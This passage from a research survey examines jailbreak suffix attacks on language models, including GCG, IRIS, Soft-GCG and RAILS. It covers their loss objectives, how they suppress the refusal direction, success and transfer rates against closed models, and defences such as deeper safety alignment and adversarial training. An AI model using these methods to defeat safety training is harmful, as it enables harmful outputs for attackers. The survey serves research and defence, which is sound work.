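| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2 | 20.9 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1 | 38.6 | 60.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 9.5 | 60.0 | 23.7 |

The added term clearly helped on Gemma and Llama without extra computation, but the gain on Qwen was about the size of the margin of error. Ben-Tov and colleagues also started ordinary GCG from a handwritten jailbreak. In most cases this raised universality by a similar amount with less hijacking, so hijacking is probably not the only thing that makes a suffix universal.

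Suppression lowered the models' scores on tests of ordinary usefulness by at most about two percentage points. This supports the view that existing suffixes depend on a few very strong attention links. But the study did not include a search for new suffixes with suppression switched on, so the results are only weak evidence of how well suppression would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

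Other interventions show that attention can control refusal, but not always in the same way. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), suppressing between 8 and 21 attention heads raised the success rate from 0% to 99.5% on Llama 3 and to 83.7% on Llama 2, while suppressing random heads did not. The paper does not claim that real attacks work only in this way. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that need no suffix because the attacker writes the start of the reply. Blocking early attention to that inserted text raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control test, so most of these jailbreaks still worked.

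Researchers have had less success in tracing jailbreaks to individual features, which are patterns of activation that a separate tool extracts from the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an attempt to reverse four successful attacks by zeroing the three features that had risen most in each, but this did not restore a refusal in any of them. Four cases are very few, but the failure would make sense if an attack's effect is spread over many features.

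### Searching against the refusal direction

If suffixes work by weakening the refusal direction, an attacker might do better to search for that effect directly. Cakar and colleagues tried this with a method they call Activation-Guided GCG. It keeps GCG's token swaps but drops the target phrase. In its broadest version, the loss is the squared projection on the refusal direction, averaged over all layers and token positions:

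L(s) = average of (h · r̂)²

where h is the activation at one layer and position. Narrower versions use a single layer, a single position or both. After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-chat, the success rates were, in per cent:

| What the search reduces | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| One layer, one position, pushed below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
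| One layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| All layers, one position | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| All layers, all positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction removed, no suffix | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Cakar and colleagues interpret the 91% as a sign that refusal is distributed through the model, but they acknowledge that the broader loss may simply guide the search better. The classifiers only partly support the ranking of the versions. Llama Guard's ranking matches that of the refusal-phrase check, but the HarmBench classifier's rate is highest for the narrowest version. Ordinary GCG scored 0% on both classifiers after the same number of steps, so the new objective may be a slight improvement, but almost none of its apparent successes were harmful answers.

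Two differences may explain the gap between the suffixes and the last row. First, removing the direction sets the projection to zero at every layer and token, including those of the reply, whereas a suffix can only influence the activations through the input, and 200 steps may not have reduced the projection enough. Second, the new loss doesn't reward answering the request. An attacker who knows a direction that controls refusal may therefore still lack a string that controls that direction.

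### Soft-GCG and larger models

The same paper introduces a faster search, Soft-GCG, which does not use the refusal direction. It aims at ordinary target text but replaces the choice of tokens with a gradual one. For each position i, the program keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, in a vector φᵢ, and turns the scores into proportions:

pᵢ = softmax((φᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

Softmax makes the proportions positive and sum to one, gᵢ is random noise, and τ is a temperature. The model receives the embeddings of all the tokens, blended in these proportions. At a high temperature, one position may be a mixture of "cup", "sour" and "tree". As the program lowers the temperature, the mixture approaches a single token, so little should change when the program picks the token with the highest score. Earlier relaxations had lost most of their effect at this step.

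A Soft-GCG run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, a reported 33-fold speed-up. Soft-GCG is faster because it adjusts all positions at once and doesn't test hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step. Cakar and colleagues also report a higher success rate than GCG's, but they judged success only by refusal phrases and generated one suffix per configuration, so the evidence for the quality of the strings is much weaker than the evidence for the speed.

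Soft-GCG did worse on the larger Gemma 3 models within its computing budget, and Cakar and colleagues suggest that such models may spread refusal over more dimensions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones of refusal directions with more dimensions. But Arditi and colleagues got Qwen 72B to comply with 78% of HarmBench requests by removing a single direction. Cakar and colleagues did not measure refusal inside the Gemma models, so a search that was too short is an equally good explanation. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the search harder, but it is the same at every model size, so it can't by itself explain the decline.

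According to the abstract, larger models resisted the activation-based attack as well. The paper gives results for that attack only on Llama-2-7B-chat.

### Patterns in the strings, and the case of extraction

Geiping and colleagues found recurring patterns in optimised strings, even though the strings look random. Many resemble fragments of computer code, and the model may respond as if it were running a program instead of holding a conversation. Many switch between languages, often using German, Russian or Chinese words. Others blur the line between speakers, with pieces that resemble the template's markers or with brackets left open. The model sometimes closes such a bracket in its reply and then returns to its normal behaviour, as if the forced text had belonged to the user's message. The researchers also found tokens that seldom occur in training text and are left over from how the vocabulary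 was built.

These patterns come from reading the strings, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment on the model. The closest thing to an experiment was restricting which tokens the strings could contain. Extraction still worked without code-related tokens, and strings made only of symbols also worked as jailbreaks. Geiping and colleagues therefore write that they see "no evidence" that the patterns are necessary.

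Extraction strings have the same code-like framing and language switching as jailbreak strings, and they often add words related to repetition or position. The two kinds may be similar only because the same search method was used on the same model. Other results suggest that they don't fully share a mechanism. Hui and colleagues extracted prompts from GPT-J and OPT, which had no refusal training, so those strings can't have worked by suppressing a trained refusal. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak but comparatively hard to extract prompts from.

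The attention results suggest another difference between jailbreaks and extraction. A jailbreak suffix can succeed while the request's influence on the template tokens almost disappears, but a model can't copy a system prompt accurately unless information from it reaches the reply. An extraction string might still start the copying by dominating the template tokens, after which the model would draw on the system prompt token by token. The experiments by Arditi, Ben-Tov, Wollschläger and Cakar and their colleagues all used jailbreaks, so they don't show whether this happens. Researchers could block attention from an extraction string to the template tokens and see whether the copying stops. They could also restore the refusal direction in a model told to keep its prompt secret, to test whether extraction has to overcome refusal in that case.

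## How far jailbreak strings carry over to other models

Gradient-based attacks on closed models depend on strings transferring from open ones. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that the strings often did transfer. Later researchers using the same basic method got much lower transfer rates on many models, and several groups have since tried to raise the rates and explain why they vary so much.

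### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on 25 requests and two models at once, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They did this twice to get two suffixes. For a third suffix, they added two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests with five commercial models. The success rates, in per cent:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
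|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and a plain agreeing phrase | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

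The last row has the highest rates because the attacker gets up to four tries per request. The attacker got even more tries against PaLM 2, because the researchers drew eight replies from it for each string and counted a success if any complied. The paper's text gives other figures for the same models, including 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table is a better guide because it shows how each rate came about.

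Joining the suffixes together made the attack succeed much more often on GPT-3.5 but less often on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the message and requested clarification. A string can therefore fail on a new model because it is too garbled, even if the model has not detected that the request is harmful.

Zou and colleagues also tested open models they hadn't used in the search, and success rates on several were close to 100%. One of these was Pythia-12B, but asking it in plain words to begin with an agreeing phrase worked just as well, so the suffix had little refusal to overcome.

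Searching longer didn't always improve transfer. In the run on four models, the transfer rate rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the four source models kept decreasing slowly. The later swaps probably exploited details of those models that other models don't share.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), where "trigger" means an optimised string, Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed that such strings carry over to models in general. Angell, Brinkmann and He cite that paper in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models that developers have tuned heavily for safety or trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the replies that people prefer. The near-zero rates on Claude 2 were earlier evidence of this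 inconsistency.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *Guiding not Forcing* that ordinary GCG strings transferred poorly, even to weak models. Strings optimized on Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked for only 17.8% of requests to Vicuna, which is very easy to attack directly.

### Suppressing refusal during the search

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) began by making one ordinary GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and trying every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, while the best single suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Oddly, even the average suffix had a higher success rate across all 50 requests than suffixes had on the requests they were made for.

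This is possible only because the search doesn't always find the best possible suffix for each request. Luck is part of the explanation, since repeating the search with ten random seeds produced suffixes of very different strength. Some requests also produced better suffixes than others, even after the researchers allowed for luck. The 88% is somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues chose the best suffix by its score on the same 50 requests, but they used new requests in their later tests on closed models.

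They suspected that the strong suffixes happened to switch off refusal in general, so they designed an objective, IRIS, that rewards this directly:

L(s) = −(1 − β) × log P(y | x, s) + β × Σ (r̂ · h)²

The second term, summed over the model's layers at the last input token, penalises activations h that point along the refusal direction r̂, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The target y is the answer that the open model gives when the researchers remove its refusal direction, whereas GCG uses a stock phrase.

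With this objective, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 58% when each suffix was tested only on the request it was optimized for. The search by Cakar and colleagues, which also targeted the refusal direction but had no target text, produced hardly any harmful answers on Llama 2. Keeping a term that rewards an actual answer may explain the difference, although the two studies used different models and judges.

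Huang and colleagues then took the best suffix from Llama 3 and tried it on closed models with 50 new AdvBench requests. They also added their objective to the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, and compared both with SCAV, a related attack that also starts from handwritten text. The success rates with one string, in per cent:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
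| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| SCAV | 72 | 54 | 70 | 60 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

AutoDAN with IRIS also worked on reasoning models. It succeeded on 54% of the requests with OpenAI's o1-mini, 48% with its o1-preview, 66% with its o3-mini, and 90% with DeepSeek's reasoning model.

These high rates come from AutoDAN with IRIS, which needs the open model's activations but doesn't use gradient search. It starts from text that a person wrote and improves it by evolution. The version of IRIS that uses gradient search reached 22% on GPT-4o. IRIS added 20 percentage points to each method on that model, so the refusal term probably helps transfer, but AutoDAN's higher rate without IRIS came from its handwritten text.

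The IRIS strings also worked against circuit breakers, a kind of safety fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. On a version of Llama 3 with this defence, one string from AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests, and at least one of 50 strings succeeded on 65%. The paper that introduced the defence reported that GCG, with full access to the defended model, succeeded on only 2.5%. On the AdvBench requests, the success rate was 74% for GCG with IRIS and 46% for AutoDAN with IRIS.

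As with the early DeepSeek model, the direct search had evidently missed stronger strings. The transfer was also between closely related models, because the defended model is a fine-tuned version of the Llama 3 model that the strings came from.

### Asking less of the reply

Yang and colleagues think ordinary GCG strings transfer badly because the target phrase asks for too much. Suppose the target for a bread recipe is "Here is how to bake bread", but the model would naturally start with "To bake bread, first". The search then has to change the model's wording as well as its willingness to answer. They call this unnecessary part of the loss the response pattern constraint:

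L_pattern = L(target opening) − L(opening the model would actually write)

A second unnecessary part comes from the end of the target. One model writes "Step 1" in bold and another writes it plainly, so a search that forces one format may find a string that suits only one model. If the first t tokens are enough to start a real answer, the loss on the model's actual opening divides into

L = L(tokens 1 to t) + L(tokens after t)

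and only the first term matters for the attack.

Measurements on Llama 3 support the first idea. When the model answered harmless questions, its average loss on the first ten tokens of its own replies was between 0.04 and 0.24. With strings from ordinary GCG, the loss on the target stayed well above this range even after the jailbreak worked, so the target was still an unnatural way for the model to begin a reply.

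Their method states the desired opening in the prompt and computes the loss on its first few tokens only. They optimised each string on 20 HarmBench requests, tested it on 200, and repeated every experiment three times. The table gives average success rates in per cent, for strings from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-chat. "Guided" is the new method, and GCG is a slightly improved version of the original:

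| Target model | GCG, from Llama 3 | Guided, from Llama 3 | GCG, from Llama 2 | Guided, from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 | 88.2 | 18.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5 | 87.5 | 25.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 80.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0 | 58.8 | 32.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 15.8 |
| The other Llama model | 2.2 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
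| Average | 18.4 | 50.3 | 20.5 | 49.9 |

The average success rate of strings transferred from Llama 3 rose from 18.4% to 50.3%, mostly because of large gains on models that are easy to attack. The new strings still failed on GPT-4 for more than four requests in five.

Nearly all of the improvement came from stating the opening in the prompt. With that change alone, the average was 44.8% for strings from Llama 3 and 49.3% for strings from Llama 2. Shortening the target without stating the opening lowered both averages slightly, to 14.1% and 18.6%. The evidence that the end of the target hinders transfer is therefore weak.

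The instruction alone may also account for some of the effect, since a plain phrase of agreement raised GPT-4's attack success rate in the 2023 tests even without a suffix.

### Searching across vocabularies without gradients

GCG combines source models most easily when they share a vocabulary, as Vicuna and Guanaco do. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, avoid this restriction by not using gradients. Their method, RAILS, makes random token swaps in the current string, gives the resulting text to each model in its own tokens, and keeps the candidate with the lowest combined loss:

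L(s) = w₁L₁(s) + w₂L₂(s) + … + w_M L_M(s)

The weights w shift towards the models that the string doesn't yet jailbreak. The search needs each model's output token probabilities, but not its parameters.

RAILS also changes the loss to avoid the trap described earlier, in which a suffix makes every target token likely except the first. It assigns a fixed, large penalty to each target token after the point where the model's own output departs from the target, so improving the end of the phrase doesn't lower the loss until the beginning is right.

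At the end of the search, the program collects some low-loss candidate strings and some from other stages. It tests them on the source models with a harmfulness classifier and sends up to 20 of the successful ones to the target.

Without these additions, random search on Llama 2 did about as well as GCG with the same number of loss evaluations (42% and 45%, respectively). The full method reached 80%, or 78% with only one final try. Checking candidates on the source model before the attack evidently helped much more than gradients did. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that GCG discards many working strings.

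For transfer, Nurlanov and colleagues varied the set of source models and tested on three closed ones. Some of their results, in per cent:

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

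The headline rates of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% come from the set of source models that worked best against each target, and an attacker wouldn't know that set in advance.

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that their strings transfer mainly because they were optimised across different vocabularies. The fairest comparison in their table is between strings optimised on Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a vocabulary, and strings optimised on Llama 2 and Qwen, which don't. The Llama 2 and Qwen strings did better on all three targets. However, every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/41, so the test set probably had only 41 requests. If so, the differences are three requests on GPT-3.5, one on GPT-4 and five on Gemini. On GPT-4, strings optimised on three models including Llama 2 did no better than strings optimised on Llama 2 alone. A second vocabulary may well help, but this test is too small to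 establish that it is the main cause.

Longer suffixes worked better on the source model but transferred less well than shorter ones. This resembles the 2023 finding about long searches, where more freedom to fit the source model also made the attack less effective on other models.

### Similar models and strong attacks

Zou and colleagues suggested that jailbreak strings worked well on GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. More generally, a string might transfer when two models process text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

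The study used a fixed collection of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. Most of these strategies do not use gradients. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge based on GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful it was. The average of the ten scores is the prompt's strength on that model, and the highest score is its success.

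To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation for each one. They then found each prompt's nearest neighbours, the other prompts whose activations lay closest to its own. If N_A is the set of neighbour pairs in model A and N_B the set in model B, then

similarity = (number of pairs in both N_A and N_B) / (number of pairs in either)

For example, suppose a question about baking bread has three neighbours in each model, and two of them are the same in both. There are four different neighbours in total, so the similarity for that question is 2/4, or 0.5.

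Angell and colleagues checked how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for all 380 ordered pairs of models. The prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

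The researchers then made models more similar by training one model (the student) to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. This raised the similarity between Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the imitated model after the training. The same was true of new GCG strings optimised on the students. The students had seen none of the other model's replies to harmful requests, so copying those replies can't explain the transfer.

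This is the best causal evidence that similarity matters, but the training also taught the student the other model's wording and format, which would help a target phrase transfer if Yang and colleagues are right. Angell and colleagues note that transfer and similarity didn't follow the same curve during training. They suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

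### How far a suffix pushes away from refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines individual strings instead of pairs of models. The team ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, for each of four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama-2-7B-chat. They then tried the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model on the other requests. They judged success with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time.

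Let a be the activation for a request alone, a′ the activation after adding a suffix, and r the refusal direction. They measured

- how strongly the request triggers refusal, a · r
- the suffix push, a · r − a′ · r
- the orthogonal shift, the length of the part of a′ − a at right angles to r

In an invented example with two dimensions, r is (1, 0), a is (5, 2) and a′ is (1, 5). The request's score is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 1 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

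The suffix push was the most consistent predictor of whether a suffix worked on a new request. When the researchers considered the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. The orthogonal shift also predicted success by itself, but when they included all three measurements, its effect was small and changed sign between models. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one the suffix came from had little effect.

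These results mostly concern transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For strings transferred from Llama to Qwen, the suffix push again predicted success. So few strings worked from Qwen to Llama that Ball and colleagues found no significant effects.

The suffix's push against the refusal direction may also explain little, since researchers already knew that weakening this direction prevents refusal. It is harder to explain why a suffix made on one model weakens the refusal direction in another.

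Changing these quantities experimentally had small effects. Rewording requests to trigger refusal less was only weakly related to higher success rates, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Adding a reward for the push to the GCG loss raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but stronger settings lowered it below the rate without the reward.

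Huang and colleagues had reported a far larger gain from a similar term, but they used a larger Llama model and a different target text. They measured that gain by scoring each suffix only on its own request, while Ball and colleagues averaged over 20 requests. Nobody has tested the two versions under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from IRIS comes from suppressing refusal.

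### Text transfers and internal changes mostly don't

Text jailbreaks had transferred between language models, but two groups had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that accept both images and text. To explain this difference, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack can transfer if it changes the input, which all models share, while an attack that changes a model's internal representation can transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

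They prove this for a simple case. Let one network compute f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects them equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the outputs change by

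w · δ in the first network, and w · (Qδ) in the second

Suppose that w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees. The attack then changes the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. If Q is instead a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second's output by about √(2/(πH)) times as much on average, and the change is equally likely to be in the intended direction or the opposite one. With 4,096 dimensions, that factor is about 1.2%.

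Gupta and colleagues then attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are optimised embeddings that are never converted to real tokens. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on another. But they did transfer among 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model that the researchers fine-tuned in different ways. The activations of these versions were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for unrelated models.

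For text attacks between ordinary language models, the researchers relied on the 2023 results instead of running a new test. They did run GCG on 16 models that accept images, but gave them only text. They optimised each suffix on two of the models and tried it on the other 14. Some suffixes worked every time on some models and never on others, and success was somewhat more common when the models shared a language model. The fact that text attacks act on the input helps explain why they can transfer at all, but it doesn't predict which models a string will work on.

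### Testing the explanations against each other

Gupta and colleagues and Angell and colleagues measure different things, so their findings on whether internal similarity matters for text may not conflict. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves every prompt with the same neighbours, so the original and rotated versions would be identical by Angell's measure, but a soft prompt would fail to transfer between them. Text probably transfers when two models organise inputs in similar ways, while an internal attack also requires them to use the same coordinates. The suffix push could then be the last step, where a string transfers because it causes a similar drop in refusal in a similar model.

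Jailbreak strings often transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. Strings from Llama 3.2, for example, worked much better on Qwen2.5 than strings from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't alone explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, so their main analysis couldn't detect the difference.

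Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the target's own resistance accounts for much of the variation. The six other targets fell in the same order, from Vicuna as the easiest to Gemma as the hardest, whether the guided strings came from Llama 3 or Llama 2. If similarity to the source were the main factor, changing the source should have changed the order. Strings from each Llama model also transferred fairly poorly to the other, even though one company made both. Two sources are too few to settle this, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 may be about equally similar to each of the other models.

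The same results weaken the suggestion that GPT-3.5 was an easy target in 2023 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. With ordinary GCG, GPT-3.5 was also the easiest target for strings optimized on either of the two Llama models, which Meta trained separately. GPT-3.5 may simply have been less resistant than the other targets.

This would also explain the high transfer rates of PLeak's extraction strings, since the target models had little or no refusal training. To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to generate strings on many source models, measure the suffix push on each target, and compare how well the push, the similarity between source and target, and the target's general resistance predict success. None of these studies took all three steps.

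### Why the published rates can't be ranked

Four of the studies give a rate for GCG strings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In per cent:

| Study | Source models | Requests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, highest rate with one short suffix | Vicuna, with or without Guanaco | 388 | 47.4 | 34.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 50 from AdvBench | 20 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 | 200 from HarmBench | 46.8 | 5.8 |
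| Nurlanov and colleagues, for comparison with RAILS | several open models | HarmBench | 53.5 | 19.5 |

The last two rows refer to the same version of GPT-4, from November 2023, yet one rate is more than three times the other. Both rates could be correct because the studies used different source models, but readers can infer little about a target model from a rate alone.

The number of tries has a large effect here too. On o1-mini, one string from AutoDAN with IRIS succeeded on 54% of the AdvBench requests, and 50 strings succeeded on 88%. The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On o3-mini, IRIS beat SCAV 66% to 40% with one string each, but SCAV led 80% to 78% with 50. RAILS had up to 20 tries per request when it outperformed GCG on closed models.

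When Huang and colleagues switched from AdvBench to HarmBench, they also changed the judge, and the same attack's success rate fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges exaggerate transfer, while Huang and colleagues say that their judge missed successful IRIS attacks, especially when the model answered in another language or in code.

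Closed models also change over time. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing, so a later test of the same strings might partly measure how the companies responded. Companies can also put filters around a model. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's service rejected some of their prompts before they reached o1, so the rate for o1 reflects the whole service, not only the model.

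None of these transfer studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. RAILS appeared in January 2026, but its closed targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2023 or 2024. The newest OpenAI model that Huang and colleagues attacked was o3-mini, from early 2025, and ordinary GCG failed on all 50 requests even with 50 strings. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier come from prompt injection, with strings from one small model. We therefore can't use the success rates on older models to estimate those on current ones, and the failures on o3-mini and GPT-5 don't show that a better search would also fail.

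## What the results imply for refusal training and safety fine-tuning

Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful reply but leaves the model able to write it. An attacker with the weights can therefore search for a prompt that makes the reply likely again, and the training does not guarantee that the search will fail. When researchers removed the refusal direction, models that had refused nearly all harmful requests complied with most of them, which is the clearest evidence that the ability survives.

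An experiment on a mixture-of-experts model gives similar evidence. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model, OLMoE, until 99% to 100% of its replies to three kinds of jailbreak were harmless. When they forced the model to process the same prompts with its routing from before the fine-tuning, the share of harmless replies fell to between 54% and 61%, still above the original model's 10% to 47%. Much of the added safety had come from sending these prompts to different experts, while the experts behind the harmful replies could still produce them. Restoring the old routing means changing the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't show that a string of text could do the same.

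### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that refusal training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful answer h with n tokens is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts the answer times the probability that it finishes once it has started. Training can make this product very small by lowering only the first probability. In the extreme case, the model never starts the answer but would always finish it if started. A jailbreak suffix that forces an agreeable opening gets past this kind of training because the rest of the answer is still likely.

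Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training stops at this shortcut. First, people who write example replies for a model rarely write one that opens harmfully and then refuses. Second, in reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gives them almost no harmful openings to penalise.

To measure the effect, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers to them. At each token of these answers, they compared the predictions of a chat model with those of the base model it came from, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

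D = Σ P_chat(v) × log(P_chat(v) / P_base(v)), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

D is zero when the two models make the same prediction. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

The researchers also wrote the start of the reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% to 16.4% when its reply had to begin with a refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. A few tokens thus gave the base model most of the safety of the chat model, which gave no harmful replies without prefilling. When the reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model complied with 42.1% of the requests. With 40 tokens, it complied with 57.0%, not far below the base model's rate without prefilling.

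These are all measurements. It is an inference that shallow training explains why suffix attacks work, since none of these experiments used a suffix. Qi and colleagues tested the inference indirectly, by training Llama 2 to refuse at later points in the reply and checking whether GCG became less effective. They minimised

α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over training examples, r is a refusal, and h₁ … h_k are the first k tokens of a harmful answer. In half of the examples k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number up to 100, so the model learned to break off a harmful answer and refuse. The second term keeps the model's replies y′ to harmless requests x′ as they were, and α balances the two. The success rates, in per cent:

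| Attack | Original Llama 2 | After the deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, the researchers' 330 requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The training had little effect on the model's usefulness. Its replies beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

The drop in GCG's success rate supports the inference that its suffixes work partly by forcing an agreeable opening. But prefilling almost stopped working, while GCG kept about half of its success on the researchers' own requests and about 29% of it on AdvBench. If suffixes worked only by forcing the opening, the two attacks should have lost about the same share. The attention experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that suffixes do more, because blocking them stopped many jailbreaks even when the agreeable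 opening was already there. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on more refusals, since half of the examples had no harmful opening.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the effect of a common kind of safety training still weakens after the opening of a reply. Ordering the training examples in stages made the suppression of harmful text at tokens 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strong, on average over three models, and helped the models resist prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the reply gets longer. This signal is mostly hidden in ordinary text, but it appears when researchers insert the template tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of the reply. The internal state can therefore indicate harm even while the model continues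 a harmful answer, and a defender could use that signal.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. The program searches for a prompt that breaks the current model, adjusts the weights so that the prompt no longer works, and repeats the process. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the loss for the original version as

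E[−log P(r | x̂) − log(1 − P(h | x̂))] + E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

where x̂ is the prompt that the search found to make the harmful answer h most likely. The first term rewards a refusal in spite of the attack, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third preserves ordinary replies. R2D2, the method of Mazeika and colleagues, works in this way with GCG strings, and the constant searching makes it expensive.

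Training in embedding space avoids the slow search for tokens. The program adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the request and uses ordinary gradient descent to find the worst combination:

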